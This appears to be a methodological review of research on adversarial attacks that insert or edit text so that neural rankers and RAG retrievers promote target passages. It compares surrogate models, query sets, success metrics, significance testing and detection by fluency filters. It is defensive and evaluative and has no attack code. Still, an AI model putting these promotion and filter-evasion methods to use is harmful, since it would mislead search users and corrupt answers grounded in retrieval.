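| Rank-biased overlap with the victim | 66.2 | 31.2 | 37.6 |
| PRADA | 3.5% | 1.4% | 1.9% |
| Brittle-BERT | 81.3% | 33.2% | 43.4% |
| PAT | 30.6% | 8.5% | 2.7% |
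| IDEM | 87.4% | 74.8% | 65.3% |

Brittle-BERT did worse with the weak surrogate than with the generic ranker, although the weak surrogate shares more of the victim's top ten. The other measure of agreement may explain this. Rank-biased overlap compares two rankings at every depth $d$. If $A_d$ is the share of documents that the first $d$ places have in common, it is

$$\mathrm{RBO} = (1-p)\sum_{d \ge 1} p^{\,d-1} A_d .$$

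Chen and colleagues set $p$ to 0.7, which gives the first three depths weights of 0.30, 0.21 and 0.15, so two rankers get a high value mainly by agreeing on the first few results. By this measure, the generic ranker is closer to the victim than the weak surrogate is, and the results of Brittle-BERT and PRADA follow the same order.

This makes sense for Brittle-BERT, which keeps changing tokens until it reaches the highest score it can find, so it needs a surrogate whose highest scores go to the same kinds of text as the victim's. A surrogate trained on just 200 queries has probably learned some quirks of those queries, and an unrestricted search will exploit them. The weak surrogate also led the search to the strangest tokens, which fits this explanation. The attacked passages had a perplexity of 131.3 with the weak surrogate, compared with 117.7 with the generic ranker and 107.9 with the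 close surrogate.

Three surrogates are too few to be conclusive, and the other two attacks follow the shared top ten instead. PAT used its own surrogates, so the agreement figures don't describe them exactly. Quirks in the surrogate affect IDEM less because it doesn't use one to write its sentences.

The surrogate also affects which attack wins. On Hard-5, Brittle-BERT beat IDEM by 61.5% to 54.3% with the close surrogate, but lost by 9.0% to 39.6% with the weak one and by 17.7% to 29.1% with the generic ranker. A paper that tested only one of these conditions could have reported either attack as the stronger one. EMPRA's lead over IDEM is much steadier. On Easy-5, it is 8.2, 8.3 and 9.0 points with the close, weak and generic rankers, according to the figures that Bigdeli and colleagues published for EMPRA. However, EMPRA probably inserted more text in all three cases.

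Attacks that need the victim's gradients don't always lose much when they use a surrogate's instead. Wei and colleagues ran SentAttack with the victim itself and with a surrogate trained on lists of ten results. On web documents of mixed difficulty, 38.8% reached the top ten with white-box access and 35.2% with the surrogate. The surrogate's figure fell to 32.1% when random training examples replaced the difficult ones.

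### How often the attacker may query the victim

The number of queries alone is a misleading measure, because some queries to the victim are much harder to make than others. To train a surrogate, the attacker runs ordinary searches and saves the results, which any user could do. To test a draft, the attacker has to get the victim to rank a newly written text. On a real search engine, that means publishing the page and waiting for the engine to index it again. IDEM uses 6,837 ordinary searches to train its close surrogate and tests no drafts. AttChain uses no surrogate but tests 25 drafts for each target.

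CRAFT tests many drafts while building its training data. Bigdeli and colleagues don't state how many sentences the language model wrote in each round of the search. If it wrote five sentences and each passage had five positions to insert them, one round for all 10,000 targets would take 250,000 tests on MiniLM, the main victim model. Training with direct preference optimisation then adds more tests.

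CRAFT also uses a ranking model at attack time, and it is unclear whether that model is the victim. If it is, CRAFT selects its final sentence using the victim's actual rankings, while IDEM and EMPRA rely on a surrogate's estimates.

Bigdeli and colleagues don't name the surrogate that guided the baselines, but their results are a strong clue to which one it was. Their tests on the TREC queries used the same victim and the same rules for choosing targets as the IDEM experiments. The table compares the top-10 rates from the two papers.

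| Attack and targets | CRAFT tests, TREC 2019 | CRAFT tests, TREC 2020 | IDEM tests, close surrogate | IDEM tests, weak surrogate | IDEM tests, generic ranker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAT, Easy-5 | 3.6% | 2.3% | 30.6% | 8.5% | 2.7% |
| Brittle-BERT, Easy-5 | 42.1% | 42.2% | 81.3% | 33.2% | 43.4% |
| Brittle-BERT, Hard-5 | 16.1% | 20.1% | 61.5% | 9.0% | 17.7% |
| IDEM, Easy-5 | 63.9% | 60.4% | 87.4% | 74.8% | 65.3% |

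All four rows fit the generic ranker far better than the other two, so the baselines in the CRAFT comparison very likely used a ranker that had learned nothing from the victim. CRAFT, however, had learned from the victim's rankings of many thousands of edited passages. AttChain is the exception because it takes its feedback from a ranker during the attack.

This difference is large enough to matter. On the TREC 2019 queries, CRAFT led IDEM by 15.6 points on Easy-5. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, replacing the generic ranker with the close surrogate improved IDEM by 22 points and Brittle-BERT by 38. Bigdeli and colleagues could reply that doing without a surrogate is the point of CRAFT, and that poor surrogates are a real weakness of the older attacks. But an attacker who can collect the feedback CRAFT needs could also use it to train a good surrogate, so a fair test would give each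 baseline a surrogate trained on that feedback.

### Does CRAFT's lead carry over to other victims?

Bigdeli and colleagues also had four other models rank the finished texts. CRAFT didn't use these models for training feedback or to choose its sentences, so the tests remove its most direct advantage. DistilRoBERTa and ELECTRA are cross-encoders like MiniLM, Qwen3-Embedding compares vectors, and RankZephyr is an LLM reranker. The table gives the share of MS MARCO targets in the top ten for the Llama version of CRAFT and for the best baseline in each case.

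| Victim | Easy-5: best baseline | Easy-5: CRAFT | Hard-5: best baseline | Hard-5: CRAFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniLM (used in training) | 43.5% (EMPRA) | 44.5% | 12.2% (AttChain) | 22.2% |
| DistilRoBERTa | 37.1% (EMPRA) | 43.1% | 15.4% (EMPRA) | 23.5% |
| ELECTRA | 42.9% (EMPRA) | 43.1% | 14.6% (EMPRA) | 17.0% |
| Qwen3-Embedding | 23.2% (AttChain) | 27.6% | 6.8% (AttChain) | 4.6% |
| RankZephyr | 15.9% (AttChain) | 19.0% | 3.6% (AttChain) | 5.6% |

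On Easy-5, CRAFT's lead is larger on three of the new victims than on MiniLM, so it can't have learned only MiniLM's peculiarities. The evidence from Hard-5 is weaker. CRAFT leads by ten points on MiniLM and eight on DistilRoBERTa, but by only about two on ELECTRA and RankZephyr. On Qwen3-Embedding it loses to AttChain, although it brings more targets into the top 50 (31.4% against 27.4%). This loss doesn't recur on the TREC queries, where CRAFT brings 26.5% of the 2019 Hard-5 targets into Qwen3-Embedding's top ten, compared with 17.5% for the best baseline.

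These tests only partly address the concern about unequal knowledge. DistilRoBERTa and ELECTRA were fine-tuned on MS MARCO, as MiniLM was, so MiniLM's feedback is probably a good surrogate for theirs. The baselines' generic ranker was trained on other data and lacked this advantage. The results on Qwen3-Embedding and RankZephyr are better evidence because those models differ more from MiniLM, whose feedback was used to train CRAFT.

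### How many results the attacker sees

Attackers also differ in how much of the victim's ranking they can see. Earlier attacks on dense retrievers assumed that the system returns 100 web documents or 1,000 passages per query. Wei and colleagues consider this unrealistic for retrieval-augmented generation, in which a language model answers questions from retrieved text, because such systems usually retrieve five to ten documents. SentAttack's attacker therefore sees only ten.

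To measure the effect of the short lists, they also ran a version that uses the long lists directly. The two versions' success rates differed by at most 1.4 points. Among Easy web documents, 55.4% reached the top ten with the short list and 55.8% with the long one. Among Hard documents, 34.9% did with the short list and 33.5% with the long one.

This suggests that an attacker can replace a long list with many short ones if the system permits enough searches, not that the length of the list is unimportant. The version with ten results makes up for its short list by submitting each result as a new query. Its success rose with the number of texts it collected, up to about 500 for web documents and between 900 and 1,000 for passages. At ten results per search, collecting that many takes at least 50 searches for web documents and 90 for passages.

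PRADA and MCARA have no such step, and Wei and colleagues don't report what happens when those attacks are limited to ten results. MCARA's figures seem to come from its original paper, which used long lists. The difference in list length therefore probably worked against SentAttack and can't explain its lead. But SentAttack's extra searches gave it information that the others may not have had.

The number of documents the retriever passes on also affects what counts as a success. Wei and colleagues sent the retriever's top 100 web documents, including the successfully attacked ones, to a reranker. Attacked documents from the Easy set ended at an average rank of 63.5, and only 13.5% of them were in the top ten. Those from the Hard set ended at an average rank of 89.7, with 4.9% in the top ten. An attack can therefore count as a success at the retrieval stage even if the page doesn't appear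 among the ten results a final system shows.

### How much computing time each attack gets

Brittle-BERT took nearly 800 hours to process Chen and colleagues' 5,000 passages, or almost ten minutes per passage. The smaller version of IDEM, which chooses among 100 sentences, took about eight seconds per passage. In the time this version needed for all 5,000 passages, Brittle-BERT would have finished about 70. Comparing them without a time limit favours Brittle-BERT, but an attacker with many pages to promote might prefer the weaker, faster method.

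The same attack can also do better with more computation. Choosing among 500 candidate sentences instead of 100 raised IDEM's top-10 rate by about 10 points on Easy-5 and 13 on Hard-5. When SentAttack started from six relevant documents instead of three, the share of mixed-difficulty passages in the first 1,000 results rose from 60.6% to 69.4%. Going from six to ten added less than 4.5 points. A new attack that examines more candidates than its baselines could outperform them for this reason alone.

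CRAFT does most of its computing during training, for which Bigdeli and colleagues used four graphics cards with 48 GB of memory each. The finished model runs in compressed form on one card. They report the hardware but not the hours, so a reader can't tell how many pages an attacker would have to promote before CRAFT used less computing in total than a method like IDEM, which needs no training beyond its surrogate.

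### Where the text goes and which words it may contain

Brittle-BERT and PAT put their triggers at the start of the passage, where MiniLM is most sensitive. IDEM and CRAFT seem to have more freedom because they may use any sentence boundary, but the value of that freedom depends on which model is used to choose the position. The search that produced CRAFT's training data used the victim to choose it, and the start was best for nearly two-thirds of the passages. IDEM chose the start for 83% of the Hard-5 passages with the close surrogate, but for only 10% with the generic ranker.

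A poor surrogate may thus lead IDEM to pick weaker sentences and put them in less effective places. This could explain some of IDEM's losses in the CRAFT comparison, if the baselines did use a generic ranker. Running IDEM with its sentence fixed at the start would show how much.

How much position matters is harder to tell from the success rates in CRAFT's training data, because the search kept only the best position for each passage. The rates for different positions therefore come from different passages. Among Easy-5 passages, 72.9% of those with the sentence at the start reached the top ten, compared with 54.4% of those with it after the first sentence and 22.4% of those with it after the fourth or later. The passages that did best with a late position may have been difficult to promote from any position.

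CRAFT bans answering or copying the query, but its rivals don't. This should put CRAFT at a disadvantage, given how well Query+ works on MiniLM.

An example from the paper suggests that the ban barely limits CRAFT. The query is "learn how to fill out income tax return", and the target, a passage about tax forms for employees, starts at rank 72. IDEM's sentence lifted it to rank 60, EMPRA's text to 25 and AttChain's edits to 17. CRAFT's sentence, which begins "The process of filling out income tax returns", lifted it to rank 4. That sentence doesn't copy the query, but it contains nearly all of the query's important words in almost the same order. CRAFT requires at least five query-related terms, which encourages this overlap.

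The algorithm that produces the final texts doesn't enforce the ban either. It compares only the candidates' ranks, so a sentence that repeats or answers the query would be chosen if it rose furthest. Bigdeli and colleagues could have checked for this and applied the same rule to the baselines. IDEM and EMPRA both generate many texts and then choose one, so deleting every text that contains or answers the query before that choice would be enough.

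## Why does the same attack score differently in different papers?

EMPRA, an attack that moves sentence vectors towards text that ranks well, put 95.6% of the Easy-5 targets from MS MARCO into the top ten in one experiment and 43.5% in another. Both experiments attacked the MiniLM cross-encoder, and Bigdeli was the first author of both papers. The table shows the Easy-5 top-10 rates for six attacks. The first two columns of results come from the 2026 version of *EMPRA*, which added AttChain to the comparison, and the last two come from *Led to Mislead*, which introduced CRAFT.

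| Attack | EMPRA paper, MS MARCO, close surrogate | EMPRA paper, MS MARCO, generic ranker | CRAFT paper, MS MARCO | CRAFT paper, TREC 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMPRA | 95.6% | 74.3% | 43.5% | 78.7% |
| IDEM | 87.4% | 65.3% | 32.1% | 63.9% |
| Brittle-BERT | 81.3% | 43.4% | 12.9% | 42.1% |
| AttChain | 78.2% | 44.2% | 34.5% | 64.8% |
| PAT | 30.6% | 2.7% | 1.4% | 3.6% |
| PRADA | 3.5% | 1.9% | 1.2% | 1.6% |

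The five attacks other than AttChain keep the same order in every column, but their scores vary widely, so comparing scores across columns is misleading. For example, CRAFT's rate on MS MARCO was 44.5% in its own paper, about half of IDEM's 87.4% in the EMPRA paper, yet CRAFT beat IDEM by 12 points when both attacked the same targets.

The drop from the first column to the second comes from the poorer surrogate. The drop from the second to the third needs another explanation, because the baselines in the CRAFT paper very probably used the generic ranker too. This is almost certain for the TREC queries, where the CRAFT paper's results for EMPRA, IDEM, Brittle-BERT, PAT and PRADA match the generic-ranker results in the EMPRA paper to the decimal, on both years' queries, both target sets and all four measures of rank. With 80 identical figures, the two papers almost certainly report the same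 runs.

### A test set full of difficult queries

MS MARCO queries are not generally harder than TREC queries. With the generic ranker, each of the same five attacks scored within five points of its TREC result, for either year, on 1,000 random MS MARCO queries. Only the 200 MS MARCO queries in the CRAFT tests stand out, and the way Bigdeli and colleagues chose them is a likely reason.

Of those 200 queries, 125 had been filtered out of CRAFT's training data because the search that produced the data could not move any of their Easy-5 targets into the top 10 or any of their Hard-5 targets into the top 50. A random sample of 200 would have contained about 25 such queries.

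The search's score depends heavily on which queries are in the test set. It brought 3,110 of the 5,000 Easy-5 targets (62.2%) into the top ten. None of those successes belonged to the 125 failed queries, so its success rate on the other 875 was 71.1%. If only 75 of 200 test queries were like those 875, we would expect the same search to score about 27% (0.375 × 71.1%), less than half its original score.

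This is the extreme case, because the search fails on those 125 queries by definition. Other attacks may succeed on some of them. If an attack has a success rate of $p$ on queries that passed the filter and $f$ on queries that failed it, then

$$\text{rate on all 1,000} = 0.875\,p + 0.125\,f, \qquad \text{rate on the 200} = 0.375\,p + 0.625\,f .$$

For a given first rate, the second rate is lowest when $f$ is zero, and it then equals 0.375/0.875, or 43%, of the first. The mix of queries can therefore cut a score by at most 57%. The table applies this limit to the generic-ranker results from the EMPRA paper.

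| Attack and targets | 1,000 random queries | Lowest rate the mix can explain | CRAFT's 200 test queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| EMPRA, Easy-5 | 74.3% | 31.8% | 43.5% |
| IDEM, Easy-5 | 65.3% | 28.0% | 32.1% |
| Brittle-BERT, Easy-5 | 43.4% | 18.6% | 12.9% |
| EMPRA, Hard-5 | 35.1% | 15.0% | 10.7% |
| IDEM, Hard-5 | 29.1% | 12.5% | 8.3% |
| Brittle-BERT, Hard-5 | 17.7% | 7.6% | 4.2% |

The mix could account for the whole drop for EMPRA and IDEM on Easy-5, but not for Brittle-BERT or for any of the three on Hard-5. The calculation assumes that the two papers' random samples of 1,000 queries were about equally hard and that the 75 queries in the test set were typical of the 875 that passed. With only 75 queries, the second assumption could be wrong by chance, and an unusually hard set would lower every attack's score. The baselines may also have scored lower because a weaker ranker guided them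 on MS MARCO. Brittle-BERT, which depends most on its ranker, lost the largest share of its score.

So this explanation is an inference and is probably incomplete. Bigdeli and colleagues could test it by reporting results for the 75 and the 125 queries separately. Setting aside 200 random queries before building the training data would have avoided the problem.

If anything, the hard test set puts CRAFT at a disadvantage, because CRAFT learned from the same search that had failed on most of these queries.

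CRAFT's failures give some idea of what makes a target difficult. Bigdeli and colleagues asked a language model why CRAFT's inserted sentence had failed in 100 Easy-5 cases and 100 Hard-5 cases, then grouped the answers. On Easy-5, the most common reason was that the sentence repeated what the passage already stated (40 cases). On Hard-5, it was that the sentence drifted to a related but different topic (67 cases). In one failure, for the query "what is a straddle", CRAFT inserted a definition of a financial strategy into a passage about gymnastics jumps. These explanations are a language model's untested guesses, but they suggest that difficulty depends on how a query and a passage fit together. If so, using a different set of pairs can change every attack's score.

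### When the query set changes the order

A harder set lowers every attack's score, but by different amounts. AttChain was the best baseline on the Hard-5 targets from CRAFT's MS MARCO test set, but EMPRA was well ahead of it on both TREC sets. Bigdeli and colleagues conclude that the order of the baselines changes with the query distribution.

In the EMPRA paper, EMPRA beats AttChain on MS MARCO when the queries are a random sample, by 35.1% to 24.4% with the generic ranker. AttChain leads only on the 200 selected queries, by about 15 of 1,000 targets.

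AttChain's rise on Easy-5, from behind IDEM to ahead of it, may have a different cause. Its 44.2% on MS MARCO with the generic ranker may come from an unusually weak run. With the same ranker, it scored 67.0% and 67.5% on the two TREC sets. Bigdeli and colleagues attribute the gap to AttChain's feedback loop, which they consider sensitive to the MS MARCO queries. With the close surrogate, however, AttChain scored between 77.6% and 78.5% on all three sets. It also brought more targets into the top 50 on CRAFT's difficult queries (83.9%) than on the random ones (76.6%), whereas the other attacks brought in fewer. If AttChain's normal rate with a generic ranker is nearer 67%, it was already level with IDEM before the query set changed.

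The choice of query set can also change the conclusion drawn from an ablation. On the Easy-5 targets from CRAFT's MS MARCO test set, the Llama model with supervised fine-tuning alone did worse than IDEM. It beat IDEM by 66.0% to 63.9% on TREC 2019 and by 67.7% to 60.4% on TREC 2020. On the TREC queries, the last training stage still adds a lot but isn't needed to beat IDEM.

Ratios between attacks are especially unstable across test sets. CRAFT's Hard-5 rate is about twice EMPRA's on the MS MARCO test set, where both rates are low, but only 1.29 times EMPRA's on TREC 2019 and 1.21 times on TREC 2020. CRAFT's lead in percentage points varies less, at 11.5, 12.7 and 9.2 respectively.

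### Two hundred TREC queries or 43

Two papers can use the same TREC track but test on different queries. Bigdeli and colleagues attacked all 200 queries from each year, while Karmakar and colleagues tested the one-word attack only on the 43 and 54 queries with relevance judgments.

The smaller sets make the results less certain, because targets for the same query tend to succeed or fail together. In the worst case, each query counts as a single observation, and the standard error of a rate near 50% is

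$$\sqrt{0.25/n},$$

which is 7.6 points for 43 queries, 6.8 for 54 and 3.5 for 200. Inserting one word at the start of a passage raised 56.6% of passages against the BERT reranker on the 2019 queries and 44.2% on the 2020 queries. The gap of 12 points is only slightly larger than the standard error of such a difference in the worst case, about 10 points. In the CRAFT paper, with 200 queries a year, the Easy-5 success rates of the five attacks it shares with the EMPRA paper differed by at most 2.1 points between the years.

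Papers also test the same attack under different conditions. On "TREC 2019", PRADA's success rate is 73.1% on Easy-5 in the CRAFT paper, and 96.7% or 69.8% in the one-word paper, depending on the reranker. In the one-word paper, PRADA had access to the victim's parameters, the two victims were different, and they reranked 100 passages instead of 1,000. A passage at rank 95 is near the bottom of that list but in the top tenth of the CRAFT paper's list.

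### What "Easy" means

The labels for difficulty have no common definition. The table gives the starting ranks in four sets of experiments.

| Experiments | List | Easy | Middle | Hard | Success means reaching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDEM, EMPRA, CRAFT | 1,000 reranked passages | 51–100 | none | 996–1,000 | top 10 |
| AttChain | 100 reranked web documents | 30–60 | none | last five | top 10 |
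| SentAttack, documents | Dense retriever's ranking | 101–200 | 201–1,000 | beyond 1,000 | top 10 or 100 |
| SentAttack, passages | Dense retriever's ranking | 1,000–2,000 | 2,000–10,000 | beyond 10,000 | top 100 or 1,000 |

AttChain's Hard targets are the last five documents in its lists, at ranks 96 to 100, which would count as Easy in the IDEM experiments. In the passage experiments of Wei and colleagues, who introduced SentAttack, an Easy target can start at rank 2,000, below every passage that the IDEM experiments consider.

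A lower starting rank doesn't always make the task harder, because the definition of success changes too. An Easy passage at rank 1,005 needs to rise only five places to reach the retriever's top 1,000, while an Easy-5 target at rank 75 needs to rise 65 places to reach the top ten. SentAttack brought 92.8% of its Easy passages into the top 1,000 but only 50.6% into the top 100.

Differences in experimental setup can together change a method's score greatly. PRADA's top-10 rate on "Easy" targets is at most 3.5% in the EMPRA paper, 28.4% on web documents in the SentAttack paper and 69.3% in the AttChain experiments. These experiments differ in their target bands, victim models and text lengths, and PRADA may change more words in a long document than in a short passage.

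Papers also use "Mixture" inconsistently. It refers to 32 targets in the EMPRA paper, 100 in the CRAFT paper and 3,000 (10 per query) in the SentAttack paper. The EMPRA and CRAFT papers use their sets only for measurements that are hard to run at scale, such as human ratings and grammar checks, while the SentAttack paper reports success rates on its set.

### A check inside one paper

Readers can test whether Wei and colleagues' results are consistent because of how the Mixture set was built. Each query has 30 targets, spread over the Easy, Middle and Hard bands, and Mixture is a random 10 of the 30. If the bands are equally large, an attack's Mixture rate should be close to the average of its three band rates. The table compares the Mixture rate with that average.

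| Method | Documents in top 10: average of bands | Documents in top 10: Mixture | Passages in top 1,000: average of bands | Passages in top 1,000: Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Term spamming | 26.7% | 23.0% | 52.5% | 52.0% |
| PRADA | 19.4% | 19.3% | 46.5% | 46.4% |
| MCARA | 32.0% | 32.0% | 60.5% | 60.5% |
| SentAttack, joining only | 15.9% | 15.8% | 38.5% | 37.9% |
| SentAttack, synonyms only | 31.9% | 29.8% | 64.4% | 58.7% |
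| SentAttack, both | 47.4% | 36.1% | 77.0% | 65.3% |

MCARA and PRADA match almost exactly, but the full SentAttack falls more than 11 points short on both kinds of text. Chance can't explain this gap, because drawing 3,000 targets from 9,000 should move the average by a point or two at most.

Unequal bands don't explain it either. SentAttack scores 36.1% on documents and 34.9% on Hard targets, so unequal bands could explain its score only if Mixture consisted almost entirely of Hard targets. The joining-only version succeeds on 4.5% of Hard targets, so it would then score about 5% on Mixture, but it scores 15.8%.

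A misprint is also unlikely, because Wei and colleagues report a similar rate, 35.2%, when they compare SentAttack with its white-box version on Mixture documents. That rate is just as far from the average of the bands as 36.1% is.

Wei and colleagues may have used different settings for the bands and for Mixture, but the number of starting documents probably doesn't explain the discrepancy. In their own tests on Mixture passages, even starting from ten relevant documents gave less than 74%, short of the 77.0% that the bands imply. A looser limit on synonyms might close the gap, since that setting has a large effect. They don't mention the discrepancy when they discuss these results.

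SentAttack's lead over MCARA depends on which figure is used. Averaged over the bands, it is 15.4 points on documents and 16.5 on passages. On Mixture, it is 4.1 and 4.8, so a reader can't tell whether the lead is large or modest.

The same check suggests that MCARA's oddly low 20.1% for bringing Easy passages into the top 100 is a misprint. Its Mixture rate on that measure is 23.7%, and the three bands combine to give that figure only if the Easy rate is about 33.1%. At that rate, MCARA would beat term spamming on Easy passages too.

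## When does a higher score mean a stronger attack?

Which of two attacks looks stronger can depend on the measure, even when both face the same victim and targets. The table shows the results Bigdeli and colleagues report for the Hard-5 targets in CRAFT's MS MARCO tests. The CRAFT row is for the Llama version.

| Attack | ASR | Top-10 rate | Top-50 rate | Boost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRADA | 74.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 75.5 |
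| PAT | 80.1% | 0.1% | 0.4% | 79.6 |
| Brittle-BERT | 99.7% | 4.2% | 23.4% | 744.5 |
| IDEM | 99.8% | 8.3% | 34.5% | 780.8 |
| EMPRA | 99.3% | 10.7% | 40.8% | 828.5 |
| AttChain | 99.8% | 12.2% | 42.4% | 855.2 |
| CRAFT | 100.0% | 22.2% | 70.5% | 940.5 |

### Counting any rise as a success

Five of these attacks raise at least 99.3% of the targets, so the ASR barely separates them. A passage at rank 998 has so little to do with the query that adding almost any related text raises its rank. EMPRA has the lowest ASR of the five, yet it brings more targets into the top ten than Brittle-BERT or IDEM. PAT raises 80.1% of the targets, but only one in a thousand reaches the top ten.

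For targets that start higher in the ranking, an ASR near 50% may mean that the attack does nothing useful, because an edit that changed scores at random would raise roughly half of them. PAT's ASR on the Easy-5 targets is 46.8%, and the average target falls by 3.3 places.

### How far the targets move

Boost accounts for how far targets move, but a few extreme results can dominate the average. An Easy-5 target can rise at most 99 places but fall more than 900, whereas a Hard-5 target can rise far but fall only a little. In a hypothetical example, one attack moves ten targets from rank 998 to rank 45, and another moves nine of them to rank 5 and leaves the tenth at 998. The first attack has the higher boost, 953 compared with 894, but none of its targets reach the top ten, while 90% of the second attack's targets do.

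This happens in real results too. On the Hard-5 targets from TREC 2019, Brittle-BERT has a slightly higher boost than IDEM (848.3 against 842.3), but IDEM has a higher top-10 rate (26.2% against 16.1%).

Boost is also a poor way to compare victims, because each victim gives the targets different starting ranks. CRAFT's Easy-5 boost is higher on Qwen3-Embedding than on MiniLM (129.1 against 59.7), but its top-10 rate is lower (27.6% against 44.5%). On Hard-5, RankZephyr has the highest boost of the four victims that CRAFT didn't train on, but one of the two lowest top-10 rates.

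Wei and colleagues avoid part of this problem in their SentAttack paper by dividing the gain by the starting rank. If a target moves from rank $r$ to rank $r'$, its normalised shift is

$$\frac{r - r'}{r},$$

or zero if it misses the top $k$. A rise from 200 to 50 and a rise from 2,000 to 500 both count as 75%. But a Hard web document starts below rank 1,000 and has to reach the top 100, so every success counts as at least 90%. For these targets, the measure adds little to the plain success rate.

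The average normalised shift can't exceed the success rate, since no target contributes more than 100% and failures contribute nothing. In three baseline results for web documents, the shift is higher than the success rate, so at least one of the two figures must be wrong in each case. For example, MCARA brings 50.2% of the Hard documents into the top 100 but has an average shift of 51.3%.

### Where the targets start

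An average success rate also depends on where the targets start in the ranking. Karmakar and colleagues therefore calculated a separate rate for the one-word attack in each group of ten ranks from 11 to 100. The attack works best on targets ranked about 40 to 80, so a test that drew most of its targets from those ranks would make the attack look stronger than a test that used the whole list.

They argue that these middle ranks matter because many systems pass only part of a list on to a slower model. With gradients, the attack raised documents by an average of 13 places on the BERT reranker. If the next model takes the top 50, that gain is enough for a page that moves from rank 58 to rank 45, but a page that moves from rank 95 to rank 82 still misses the cutoff.

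### Is the lead larger than chance?

Bigdeli and colleagues mark a result for CRAFT when it beats the best baseline in a paired two-tailed t-test with p < 0.05. A paired test takes the difference between two attacks on each test item and compares the average difference $\bar d$ with its spread:

$$t = \frac{\bar d}{s / \sqrt{n}}$$

Here $s$ is the standard deviation of the differences and $n$ is the number of items. With hundreds of items, a $t$ of about 2 is enough for significance.

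On the MiniLM victim, CRAFT's top-10 lead over the best baseline is significant on all three query sets for Hard-5 but on none of them for Easy-5. Its Easy-5 leads over EMPRA are 1.0 point on MS MARCO, 0.8 on TREC 2019 and 1.4 on TREC 2020. Bigdeli and colleagues nevertheless describe the 44.5% Easy-5 result on MS MARCO as "significantly outperforming all baselines".

They don't state whether an item is a target or a query. MS MARCO has 1,000 Easy-5 test targets but only 200 test queries, and the five targets for a query are not independent because all five have to beat the same passages to reach the top ten. If those passages match the query very well, all five attacks will probably fail.

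This effect is strong in CRAFT's training data. The search that produced the data brought 62.2% of the Easy-5 targets into the top ten. If each target's outcome were independent, all five would fail for about 8 of the 1,000 queries (0.378⁵ ≈ 0.8%). All five actually failed for at least 125.

Statisticians describe the loss of information with the design effect. With $m$ targets per query and a correlation of $\rho$ between them, the effective number of independent targets is

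$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}.$$

A correlation of 0.4 would make 1,000 targets equivalent to 385 independent ones. A simple model of the failures above requires a correlation of about that size, although the differences between two attacks may be less correlated.

A test grouped by query avoids the problem. If CRAFT brings four of a query's five targets into the top ten and EMPRA brings three, the query contributes one difference of 0.2. The test then uses 200 differences instead of 1,000.

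The published rates are enough to check some of the significance marks. CRAFT leads AttChain on Hard-5 by 22.2% to 12.2%. In the worst case, each attack succeeds on either all five of a query's targets or none, and the two attacks never succeed on the same query. Even then, the grouped test would give a $t$ of 2.4, so the lead would be significant.

The difference between the Easy-5 top-50 rates, 95.8% for CRAFT and 93.4% for EMPRA, is less certain. If all of a query's targets succeeded or failed together, CRAFT would fail on about 8 queries and EMPRA on about 13. If the two attacks also never failed on the same query, $t$ would be only 1.0. If the 1,000 targets were treated as separate items, $t$ would be at least 2.3. The significance mark on this result may therefore depend on whether Bigdeli and colleagues tested by query or by target.

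Two versions of CRAFT, five victims, three query sets, two target sets and four measures make 240 comparisons with the best baseline. If CRAFT were no better in any of them, about six would still favour it significantly by chance. CRAFT has far more significant leads than that, so chance can't explain the overall pattern, but it could explain a few of the smaller leads.

### Fluent text and natural text

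IDEM's edited passages are more fluent than the originals, as measured by perplexity. In the tests by Chen and colleagues, the version that chooses among 100 sentences averaged a perplexity of 36.2 on Easy-5, compared with 37.3 for the original passages.

Perplexity is an average over all tokens, so adding predictable text lowers it. Suppose a 58-token passage has a perplexity of 37.3. Adding 12 tokens with a perplexity of 25 lowers the total to 34.8, while adding 12 tokens of gibberish with a perplexity of 300 raises it to 53.3. Adding the same gibberish to a 1,129-token web page that also starts at 37.3 would raise the total only to 38.1. To detect the gibberish, a filter for long pages would have to score short stretches of text.

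Other measures rank the methods differently, as the table of results from the CRAFT experiments shows. The grammar checker LanguageTool counted the errors in 100 passages per method. The acceptability score comes from a model trained to recognise well-formed sentences.

| Text | Perplexity | Grammar errors per passage | Acceptability (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 45.1 | 2.2 | 0.8 |
| PRADA | 118.4 | 8.5 | 0.5 |
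| Brittle-BERT | 135.3 | 5.6 | 0.2 |
| PAT | 54.7 | 3.4 | 0.5 |
| IDEM | 43.7 | 2.4 | 0.7 |
| EMPRA | 40.0 | 4.0 | 0.6 |
| AttChain | 46.5 | 2.1 | 0.6 |
| CRAFT | 42.5 | 2.2 | 0.8 |

EMPRA has the lowest perplexity but nearly twice as many grammar errors as the originals. AttChain has the fewest errors, but its acceptability score is lower than IDEM's.

None of these measures tests whether a sentence makes sense. In the example about filling out a tax return, IDEM inserted "Income tax returns are required for receipt of your income tax return." The acceptability model scored the passage 0.89 with this sentence and 0.87 without it.

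Wei and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini rate the fluency of 32 texts per method from 1 to 5. SentAttack scored 3.77 and MCARA 3.81. But SentAttack joins two documents, so its text can change topic halfway through even if every sentence is fluent.

Human readers can notice such things, but the tests with people are small. Chen and colleagues had two students judge each of 32 passages per method. The students rated passages altered by the smaller version of IDEM normal 78% of the time, compared with 69% for the untouched originals, a difference of about six ratings that could easily be chance.

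The students also agreed less about the smaller version's passages than about the originals. Chen and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the share of passages on which two raters agree and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. It was 0.11 for the smaller version of IDEM, 0.54 for the larger version and 0.44 for the originals.

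Chen and colleagues consider the low kappa of 0.11 reasonable, because raters will struggle to agree about an attack that is hard to notice. But agreement was higher on the originals, which contain no attack. Kappa is low partly because raters who call most passages normal often agree by chance, which lowers kappa. If the two raters used "normal" equally often, they agreed on about 22 of the 32 passages, compared with about 24 for the originals. The test therefore can't show whether readers find IDEM's text more natural than ordinary text, or even equally natural.

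### Can a filter catch the edits?

In the first of two detection tests on MS MARCO, Bigdeli and colleagues classified every edited passage with the acceptability model and compared the share that passed with the top-10 rate. The Llama version of CRAFT scored highest on both measures. EMPRA and AttChain had high top-10 rates, but their passages passed much less often. Only 4% of Brittle-BERT's passages passed.

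This test adds little to the acceptability scores in the table, because both measure whether text is well formed, not whether it is an attack. The two averages also don't show how many passages both rise in the ranking and escape detection, which is what an attacker needs. That share is at most 4% for Brittle-BERT. It is unknown for the other attacks, because the passages that rise most may also be the ones that filters catch.

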